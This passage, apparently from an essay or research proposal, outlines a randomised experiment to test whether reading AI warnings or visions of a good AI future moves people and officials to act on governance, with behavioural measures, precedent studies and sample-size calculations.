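No study appears to have measured what people, let alone officials, did about governance after reading either a warning about AI or a vision of a good future. A suitable experiment could randomly assign participants to seven groups. One group would read nothing. Two would read a warning, two a description of a good future, and two that description followed by the obstacles to it. One group in each pair would also learn about a specific policy, why it might work and how they could support it. Each kind of text should have versions by several writers, so that the result does not depend on one writer's skill.

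Researchers would then measure whether participants take actions that require money or effort, such as donating part of their payment or contacting a representative, and check again months later. An experiment on AI and jobs by Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, is a partial model because it counts signatures on real petitions. Another precedent is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which includes a set of "Doomsday" articles to check that a single reading session can change views at all.

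The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 11,000 across all groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Few countries have that many officials who work on technology. With 200 officials in each group, researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.28 standard deviations, which is as large as the average effect of a fear appeal. They could instead send different briefings to legislators' offices and record who asks for a meeting or supports a bill. Every version would have to be accurate, because an official who noticed an exaggeration might ignore the next warning.
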